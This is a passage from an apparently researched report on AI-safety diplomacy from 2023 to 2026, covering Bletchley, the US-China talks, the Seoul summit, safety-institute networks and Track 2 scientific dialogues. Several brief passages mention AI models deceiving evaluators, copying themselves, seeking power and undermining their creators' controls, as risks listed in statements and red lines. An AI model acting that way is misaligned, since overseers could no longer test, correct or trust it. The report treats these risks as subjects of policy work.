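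Separating the sessions resolves most of the contradiction. In the official program, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak was to meet a small group of governments, companies and experts while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, reconvened the other ministers. Sunak held two sessions. The first, on priorities for the next five years, was for the United States, the European Union, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the United Nations, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video, according to The National (2023). In the second, governments and AI companies discussed testing. Meanwhile, Dowden, Donelan and Cleverly chaired roundtables for ministers on international priorities, the use of AI for development, and next steps after the summit, including a scientific report on AI risks under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to the UK government's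 *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

Wu almost certainly attended the ministers' roundtables but neither of Sunak's sessions. The Chinese ministry called the event ministerial. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, states that the next summit kept Bletchley's invitation list and invited China "to only the ministerial meeting." Reports that China was excluded are therefore right about Sunak's sessions, but the claim that it was absent on Thursday is wrong. Hall and Ray are right that Wu was in a closed government meeting, though the word "leaders" suggests the wrong meeting. A British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries, so we do not know which roundtables Wu joined.

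Sunak's second session produced an agreement on testing among ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, none of them Chinese, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments planned to have frontier models tested before and after release, and to share results where they could do so safely. Cuéllar's *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023) lists China among the countries that signed a commitment on testing before release, but the official statement rules this out. Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attended the closed final session with Sunak, US Vice President Kamala Harris and company chiefs, where one topic was how to engage China.

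Wu did not appear in the group photograph or the official handshakes. Dowden had explained on television that some sessions were for like-minded countries, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join." Britain thus kept to its first plan for the summit on the second day, excluding China from the talks about testing actual models but including it in the talks about scientific assessment. This let Sunak satisfy critics in his party while claiming Beijing's signature. He told reporters that some had said "we shouldn't even invite China" and others had said there could be no agreement with it, and that "both were wrong."

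### Two safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Sunak had announced one for Britain in his October 26 speech, built from a government task force set up in June with £100 million. The UK government described it as a global hub in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Some at the summit hoped for an independent international body, but the UK government had already scaled back its ideas for a new regulator after they met with little enthusiasm, according to The Star.

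On November 1, Harris announced an American AI safety institute at the US embassy in London, and Raimondo did so at Bletchley Park. It would sit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NDTV reported that some Conservatives suspected Washington of trying to overshadow Sunak, and that British officials denied this.

The American decision mattered because most of the models that needed testing were American. If Washington had lacked an institute, its companies might have made London their usual place for government testing. With two institutes, the American one had the stronger claim to test these models. The testing agreement strengthened that claim, because governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries." On that basis, the United States would oversee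 nearly all the leading Western models, while Britain could count mainly on Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned. To test the rest, Britain needed the companies' goodwill and Washington's cooperation.

Britain still kept a useful part of its plan. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* reports that seven leading companies promised to let the British institute test their next models before release. It describes the British and American institutes as complementary, since the American one would write guidance to support federal rules while the British one concentrated on research. Sunak presented the two institutes as a joint decision with Harris. But the idea of a single global hub was gone, and neither institute had any arrangement for testing Chinese models.

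### Britain's performance as a mediator

Britain was mainly a convener. Before the summit, Chatham House had asked whether Britain could also mediate between China and those who feared it. Britain's best claim to have done so is the declaration. Britain acted as a formulator, a mediator who drafts terms, and both powers signed its text within weeks of a serious quarrel over chips. Each would have found it harder to sign a draft written by the other. British officials also made small accommodations, such as listing Xi's initiative among worthwhile efforts in the chair's summary, next to proposals from South Korea and the African Union.

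Britain did less as a communicator. Its envoys discussed attendance with both sides but did not need to carry proposals between the two governments. Raimondo had visited Beijing in August, and Biden and Xi met two weeks after the summit and agreed that their governments would talk about AI. Britain was not a manipulator, because it could not change what either rival stood to gain or lose. It could offer China a seat beside the Western powers and some prestige, and it withheld part of that offer on the second day.

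Harold Macmillan used Britain's closeness to Washington to press Kennedy toward a test ban in 1963, and in 2023 that closeness probably made it easier for the Americans to accept Britain's decision to invite China. But it also limited what Britain could do in the longer run. CSIS found it hard to imagine Britain diverging from the United States enough to act as an independent arbiter, given their shared security policy and commercial interests.

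The harshest criticism concerned the declaration's substance. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the declaration "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes" and found nothing in it beyond earlier texts such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Raimondo and Wu's appearance on one stage was newer than this comparison suggests, because the United States was outside UNESCO from 2018 until July 2023 and so was not among the 193 members that adopted the recommendation. The criticism of the declaration's commitments is harder to answer. Lowy expected more from Biden's order and European law, and thought the testing agreement could matter if companies really cooperated, but asked what would happen with Chinese companies.

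Martin replied that the critics were judging a conference as if it were a negotiation, and that without it there would have been no meeting. He valued the framework it left behind, in which governments, companies and scientists now knew each other and had deadlines to work toward, with further summits planned in South Korea and France. He also suggested that the approaching summit had pushed Washington to issue Biden's order, which others saw as an embarrassment for Sunak. That is possible, though an order of that length must have been in preparation for months, and the administration had its own reasons to want it.

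Drexel warned that anyone who saw the two powers coming together at Bletchley was missing "the forest for the trees," since Washington had declared something close to economic war on China over AI. American diplomats complained to him that Beijing regularly put its wider contest with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate and space debris. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows rivals can cooperate without becoming friends. But that treaty imposed restraints and inspections, though mostly on countries other than the rivals themselves, and the governments at Bletchley had accepted neither.

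The summit left China and Britain with a subject they could discuss. Singer's *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (2024) reports that China's leaders repeatedly praised Bletchley, and that its premier and foreign minister had called for measures against losing control of AI. Singer does not show that the summit prompted those calls, and China's initiative had already included human control before Wu arrived in England. In May 2026, officials from the two countries held an AI dialogue in Beijing and agreed to cooperate more on governance, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department co-chaired the dialogue.

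## The first official US-China talks on AI (November 2023 to early 2025)

Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Washington and Beijing agreed to discuss AI directly, without Britain or any other intermediary. Biden and Xi reached the agreement on November 15, 2023, at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California. The official US summary, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), has one sentence on AI, in which the leaders affirm the need to address the risks of advanced systems "through U.S.-China government talks." Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported the same agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called it a modest result because it was unclear what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

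Biden also told Xi that the United States would keep preventing uses of its advanced technology that threatened its security, which is the usual justification for the chip controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, were privately convinced that AI required some form of cooperation, but that they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected the process to be slow. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, the newspaper's May 2026 article, is the fullest account of the talks from people who took part.

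Preparations took six months. In April 2024 Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, and Wang agreed in Beijing to hold the first formal meeting, according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. American officials stressed that they would not negotiate over US policies. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reported that the officials wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems and sought no particular deliverables.

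### Seven hours in Geneva

On May 14, 2024, about nine officials from each side met for seven hours at a Geneva hotel, according to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times. Tarun Chhabra, who was responsible for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American team. It included officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls.

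Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, noted that the foreign ministry's arms control department normally handles international negotiations on AI. The newsletter concluded that Beijing saw the Geneva meeting mainly as part of managing its relations with Washington, much as it had seen climate talks, while the Americans saw it as a professional exchange about safety.

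Switzerland provided the venue but did not mediate. It did not convene the meeting either, because the two governments had arranged it themselves. An AP report in the Daily Journal found no clear reason for the choice of Geneva beyond the city's view of itself as a hub of diplomacy.

### The two readouts

The governments issued no joint statement. The American readout is the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and Geopolitechs translated the Chinese one.

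| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "candid and constructive" | in-depth, professional and constructive |
| Topics | each side's approach to AI safety and managing risk | AI risks, global governance and "other issues of mutual concern" |
| Benefits of AI | sustainable development for developing and developed countries | technology that is "beneficial, safe, and fair" |
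| International rules | building a global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | a leading role for the United Nations, and widely accepted standards |
| Complaint | "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" in AI |
| Next step | open lines of communication on AI risk and safety | carrying out what the presidents had agreed at Woodside |

Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. Geopolitechs thought the American complaint about "misuse" probably referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and that the Americans raised it partly for voters in an election year. China's complaint was almost certainly about the chip controls. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, used the harsher translation "restrictions and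 suppression."

The Chinese readout reports only one shared view, that AI brings opportunities as well as risks. The American readout reports no joint conclusion and does not mention the United Nations, where China would have the support of many developing countries.

The two official readouts do not support the claim in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) that the Geneva meeting focused on military uses of AI. Neither mentions the military or lists defense officials among the participants. But Bloomberg reported that both sides stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer, so military uses probably came up.

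### Why no second round followed

For some months both governments seemed willing to continue. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, said in June that Washington was interested in further talks. One possible topic was how each country aligned frontier models with human values. In late August Sullivan met Wang near Beijing. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time." The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions AI safety but not a second round. The governments never announced a date.

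Some analysts blame the choice of delegates. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and recommend that both countries pair senior officials with technical experts. The two sides did have different aims, but their delegations differed less than Singer suggests. China's included officials from its science ministry and its internet regulator, and the two leading Americans were policy officials. Sending more Chinese engineers would not have removed the demand to lift export controls, because the delegates did not decide what China wanted.

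Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan told the paper they did so because Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap, and because China was concentrating on using AI in its economy, which made loss of control seem rather abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubted that China was so uninterested in the most powerful AI or so unaware of its dangers. He noted that leaders of Chinese AI labs had complained openly about how much a shortage of computing power held them back.

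China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned about problems of control, only six months before the Geneva talks. Its delegates may have doubted the danger, or they may have played it down to improve their bargaining position, and the public evidence is not enough to tell which. The newspaper's sources also recalled arriving with high hopes, although officials had told reporters beforehand not to expect results. Two years of disappointment may have affected their memories.

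Chinese analysts put more weight on the chip controls. Analysts in the Global Times said Washington had to abandon "technological protectionism" before the two countries could find common solutions. Geopolitechs reported from several expert meetings that the Americans kept asking whether China took existential risks seriously, while most of the Chinese cared more about their country's right to develop AI and how far the sanctions would go. The Chinese government and companies also had little confidence in American regulation, because Congress had passed no general law on AI and Biden's executive order might not survive the coming election.

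According to China-US Focus, the Chinese delegates in Geneva asked for relief from US export controls on chips and proposed joint research projects. Washington would not consider either. Singer writes that the Biden administration rejected any "chips for safety" deal, and agrees with that decision. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, cited a report that Washington might extend the controls from chips to AI software.

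The accounts from both countries are largely consistent. China wanted something in return for cooperating on safety, and the Americans had ruled out what it wanted most. Timing also made a second round less likely after August. The US election was ten weeks away, and Chinese officials had little reason to hurry into talks with an administration that would leave office in January whoever won.

### What the two presidents agreed in Lima

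Biden and Xi met for the last time on November 16, 2024, at a summit of Pacific countries in Lima, Peru. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner."

The next morning, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gave the nuclear commitment in almost the same words, but left out military AI and the need to address AI risks. The ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a spokesperson's summary released a few hours later, included both. The two governments' wording of the commitment is so similar that they had clearly negotiated it. The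 United States had made the same commitment alone in 2022. China had never done so before, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

The Lima statement has no legal force. The presidents signed nothing, and each government published the wording in its own summary. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each already meant to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and neither made its policy depend on the other's. The sentence about nuclear weapons does not mention AI, and its meaning is clear only because it appears in a passage about AI.

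The commitment is also narrow. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both militaries can still use AI to detect missiles, analyze intelligence or recommend a response. The Los Angeles Times overstated it by reporting that both sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear "command and control," which includes all of these functions. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a total ban on AI in command and control unrealistic, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Sun would rather extend the Lima commitment to Britain, France and Russia, and add detailed procedures for assessing risk.

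The presidents did not define human control. Giving an officer a few minutes to approve a computer's recommendation might satisfy the wording, although the computer would in practice have made the choice. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the statement also provides no way to check whether governments keep to it.

The Lima meeting succeeded where the Geneva talks had not mainly because the Americans asked for so little. China did not have to give up a model, a weapon or its complaint about chips. Sullivan told reporters that day that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). A week after Geneva, RSIS had suggested human control over nuclear weapons as a topic for the next talks. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban had also reached agreement by leaving out the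 part that needed inspectors.

The timing probably helped too, because both governments wanted stable relations while power changed hands in Washington, and Biden had no later meeting at which to finish the work. The chip dispute continued but did not prevent the agreement. Xi told Biden that "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a small number of technologies, was no way for a major country to behave. Biden defended the policy.

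The statement may have changed nothing if neither government planned to let a computer launch its missiles. Sullivan answered this objection in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), writing that nothing is easy to achieve in security talks with the Chinese government. The statement took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China had to differ visibly from Moscow. At the Lima briefing, Sullivan had also argued that "you need to start somewhere," and that the long-term danger was two nuclear powers with advanced AI agreeing on almost nothing in either field.

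Sullivan was defending his own work, and the long negotiation may show only that Beijing was suspicious. The point about Russia is stronger because it suggests that China gave something up by agreeing. Sullivan's main claim, that the statement was a first step, would be more convincing if the governments had taken a second.

### The dialogue lapses

Reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether Donald Trump, who had won the presidential election eleven days earlier, would carry out the agreement on AI. Sullivan had no assurances that he would. Xi had told Biden that China was ready to continue the dialogue with the incoming government, and during the transition Sullivan advised Trump's team to continue it too. He told the Los Angeles Times that the team's view was "far more laissez-faire" and that they "didn't seem particularly interested."

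This is only Sullivan's account of those conversations, but it fits what the new administration did. On January 20, 2025, his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. No second round of talks took place that year. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the administration as "relatively lukewarm" about safety talks and says the administration's dealings with China on AI centered on export controls and computing power. RSIS had warned in May 2024 that Trump might suspend the dialogue.

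Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai write in *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) that the agreement between the two presidents lasted longer than the talks. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, they named AI as a promising area for cooperation. They did not agree to restart government talks on AI until May 2026, two years after the Geneva talks.

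## The Seoul summit and the safety institutes' network without China (2024 to 2026)

One week after the Geneva talks, South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit of the Bletchley process, the series of international AI summits that had begun six months earlier. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired a video meeting of leaders on May 21, 2024, and ministers met in Seoul the next day. The hosts again invited China only to the ministers' meeting, and added innovation and inclusivity to the safety agenda.

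### What China signed in Seoul

The Chinese government signed none of the Seoul summit's three official documents. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a declaration and an annex on safety research, and 27 countries and the European Union adopted a longer Ministerial Statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, contains the texts and their signatories.

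China attended the ministers' session. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), lists 19 governments there, along with the European Commission and the United Nations. China's was the only one of the 19 that did not adopt the statement. Nine countries not on the list, including Chile, Kenya and Mexico, also adopted it. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, and MLex, in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), both reported that day that China joined the talks but did not sign.

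The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* instead reports that Chinese representatives and companies "signed ministerial and business statements." China did not sign the Ministerial Statement. The business statement would most obviously be the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a broad promise to develop AI responsibly, but none of the 14 original signatories listed in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) is Chinese. The foundation may have meant the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined on May 21. That was the only Chinese signature at the summit.

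We can only guess why Beijing did not endorse the Ministerial Statement, which set higher expectations for governments than the Bletchley Declaration had. Ministers recognized their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their own countries. They also hoped to have proposals for the next summit, in Paris, on when a model's risks become severe. Their examples were a model that could help terrorists or other private groups make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. Britain had kept China out of the talks on testing at Bletchley, so signing in Seoul would have tied Beijing to a program it had no part in designing. But the statement is not binding, and India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia accepted it.

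### Zhipu and the companies' pledge

Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Samsung, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft*. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the dangers of its models, which risks it considers "intolerable," and how it will keep its models from posing them. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, described the result as "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models." But each company sets its own thresholds, and no outside body enforces them. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. Three months earlier, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, knew of only three, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind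 and OpenAI.

Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, accepted the same written promise as its American competitors at a summit where its own government signed nothing. The law firm Freshfields considered it particularly significant that both Chinese and American companies had joined, given the strength of the two industries and their governments' different approaches to regulation. But Zhipu made the promise only on its own behalf, and larger Chinese developers did not join, including Tencent, which attended the ministers' session the next day.

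In January 2025 the US Commerce Department, which also housed the American safety institute, added Zhipu to its Entity List despite the company's pledge. American firms therefore need a license to sell to Zhipu. Two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, still signed the commitments in Paris the next month.

The idea spread further inside China when an industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology drew up its own safety commitments. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that 17 companies signed them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. These commitments covered more of China's leading developers than the Seoul text did. The paper leaves open whether the two sets will converge on a common standard.

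### The institutes' network

In their annex, the leaders announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" on the science of AI safety. They adopted the annex at the session without China, so the network began without China. Its membership changed before it started work. Germany and Italy had signed the annex but were represented through the European Union rather than holding their own seats. Kenya had not signed, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken announced in September that it would join.

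The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on November 21, 2024, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In their *Mission Statement* (2024), the members agreed to share research, develop common practices for testing advanced models, agree on how to interpret the results, and help countries with less expertise. Most of the institutes were small. CSIS put typical budgets at about $10 million a year, compared with about $65 million for Britain's.

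Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes also led the members in a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and how often it made things up when answering from a given text. The purpose was to find out whether different institutes would get comparable results from the same tests. Meta had released the model openly, so the exercise exposed no company's secrets, and a Chinese laboratory could have taken part on the same terms.

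### Arguments for and against including China

The network's founding texts do not mention China. CSIS recommended that Washington use the network to extend its leadership in AI governance, since the resulting practices would mainly affect American companies. China could hardly have been a full member of a body with that purpose. There were also practical reasons to leave China out.

Security is the most serious of them. To learn whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, testers need to draw out its full abilities, and the techniques for doing so could help a rival build stronger models. Some of these tests also rely on classified information. Adan and colleagues suggested sharing the methods for those tests only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. They also noted that companies give institutes early access to models voluntarily and might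 stop if the results were shared too widely.

Trust was also low. American officials had complained in Geneva about China's misuse of AI. China also had no national safety institute for the network to admit, but that matters less than it seems to, because CSIS reported that two members, Kenya and Australia, had not yet clearly said whether they would set up institutes either. Choosing a Chinese partner would still have been difficult, since several Chinese bodies did similar work and none represented the government on frontier safety.

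One argument for including China is that it builds some of the world's most advanced models, and an accident or attack involving one of them could affect any country. Another is that members can share many things at little risk, such as the definition of an AI incident, a list of what to test for, or software for running tests. Adan and colleagues proposed a tiered membership under which China could be an associate, with access to some working groups but no vote, or individual Chinese scientists and laboratories could be observers. Raimondo had hinted that she might invite Chinese scientists to San Francisco.

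The security argument justifies keeping China away from tests for weapons and cyberattacks, but not from everything the network does. Adan and colleagues advised the members against sharing unreleased models through the network, because the information was too sensitive for all ten to hold. If the network kept to that advice, it would have few secrets for a Chinese observer to learn. The members' reluctance to work with a rival explains China's complete exclusion better than the technical risk does.

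### China's counterpart

In February 2025, at an event beside the Paris summit, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as their country's version of a safety institute. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people about AI policy in China, trace the idea to Chinese scientists who had followed the British and American institutes since 2023. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese speakers welcomed the suggestion that China should have one. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing for the role, and some had websites that presented them as the national institute.

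The association brought several of these groups together. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. The most prominent people behind it are Andrew Yao, the computer scientist who had called for tighter regulation before Bletchley; Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises China's cabinet; and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Fu has written that it was established "with government support," but it is unclear which part of the government supports it.

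When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, the association seemed to have no dedicated staff, research team or budget. It used a phone number and address at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. It can speak for China at meetings and put foreign institutes in touch with Chinese experts. It does not test models itself, but some of its members do. One of their tests checks whether a model would advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. Outsiders sometimes find it hard to judge the quality of this work.

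Singer and colleagues give two reasons for this design. China's leaders wanted to take part in international discussions of frontier AI without imposing safety rules that might slow Chinese companies, and a network of existing bodies let them avoid choosing one of the rivals. The name is also aimed at two audiences, with "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese. At its launch, the association proposed that the United Nations should be the main platform for governing AI risk and that safety institutes should share their practices. It also called for early warning thresholds for systems that might threaten human existence. By backing a role for the institutes, China accepted work outside the United Nations, its usual choice of forum.

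Singer and colleagues think the party supports the association mainly because it wants a global role, though many of the people running the association sincerely fear catastrophe. They found a hint of influence in April 2025, when party leaders at a meeting on AI called for risk-warning and emergency-response systems. The state checks models by other means. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public. New official guidance also warns of models that improve themselves or deceive their evaluators. But no independent evaluator has a continuing right to work inside a Chinese laboratory while it develops a model.

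### The founders drop the word "safety"

By the time China had a counterpart, the original institutes were changing. In February 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It would stop working on bias and free speech and concentrate on the most serious risks, according to Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad 'despierta'*. Some saw this as an attempt to align with Donald Trump's administration and avoid its trade war. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept many of the institute's functions and remains the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). The associated consortium of more than 280 organizations dropped "safety" from its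 name in May 2026, and its tasks now include promoting American AI.

In December 2025, the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Early in 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests. It met again in Seoul that year, alongside a machine-learning conference, and finished its first guide to best practice. The guide covers how to choose a benchmark, how to make two evaluations comparable, and how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members' next subject is AI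 agents, which act on their own over many steps.

The new remit is narrower and less political. A guide to scoring benchmarks does not require a view on democracy or American leadership, so China would find it easier to accept than the Seoul Declaration, in which leaders promised to promote democratic values. However, the network's membership has not changed.

Even Britain's institute, which coordinates the network, depends on Washington for access to American models. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials judged them secure. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Washington restored access in October after lobbying by the British AI minister,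 Kanishka Narayan. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome," according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just offered his country to the United Nations as an "honest broker" on frontier AI. The episode gives Beijing a reason to doubt that offer, because the United States can decide which American models Britain reviews.

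### Contact with Chinese bodies

As of 2026 the network has no Chinese member, and its contact with China has been through individual countries. Britain's institute had approached Chinese organizations by mid-2025, and Singapore had tested models with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Such work would be hard for American officials to arrange because the academy is on the US Entity List. Kenya belongs to both the network and the organization for AI cooperation that China founded with 28 other countries in July 2026.

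In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposes linking the network to the United Nations scientific panel, which has Chinese members. That would let Chinese scientists help decide what to measure without giving Beijing a seat in the network.

In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release," according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The exchange would take place in the two countries' own new talks on AI, outside the network.

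## Scientists and Singapore as go-betweens (2023 to 2026)

While official US-China talks on AI lapsed, scientists, former officials and think tanks from both countries kept meeting unofficially, in what are known as Track 2 talks. Singapore's government hosted researchers from both countries in 2025 and 2026 and published what they agreed on. These texts don't bind any government, so their value depends on whether governments use them.

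### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research center, lists participants from the United States, China, Britain, Europe and Canada. The participants met at Ditchley Park in England and published their statement on the eve of the Bletchley summit.

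The Ditchley signatories wanted governments to make developers register models above a certain level of ability, including altered copies of open models, and to have outside auditors check frontier developers. If a model crossed a "red line," the developer would have to shut down every copy, but the signatories did not specify the red lines. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety (IDAIS 2023).

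They did so in Beijing in March 2024, where the British-Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton joined them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
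- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines

Enforcing the other lines depends on the last one, because a model that can fool its testers can pass any test for them. To enforce the lines, the scientists proposed giving countries access to global markets only if their AI rules passed an international audit. No government has accepted anything close to this.

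The next day the group presented its red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm." The press release comes from FAR.AI, the research nonprofit whose project, the Safe AI Forum, organized the meeting with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It does not name the officials, and enthusiasm at a private meeting does not commit a government to anything.

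In Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed that national safety authorities register models, report incidents to one another and prepare joint plans for emergencies. A developer whose model passed an "early-warning threshold," a level of ability close to a red line, would have to produce a safety case, meaning a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design was safe. The scientists also proposed funds for research on verification, so that states could check each other's claims about AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition." Its signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's media and technology regulator.

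The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 was about deception by AI models. The signatories argued that some existing models had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls, and asked for red lines that an international body could help verify. According to IDAIS, they again met senior Chinese officials and technology executives. TMTPost, a Chinese business news site, reported that Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, received Hinton and other guests of the city's World AI Conference that week.

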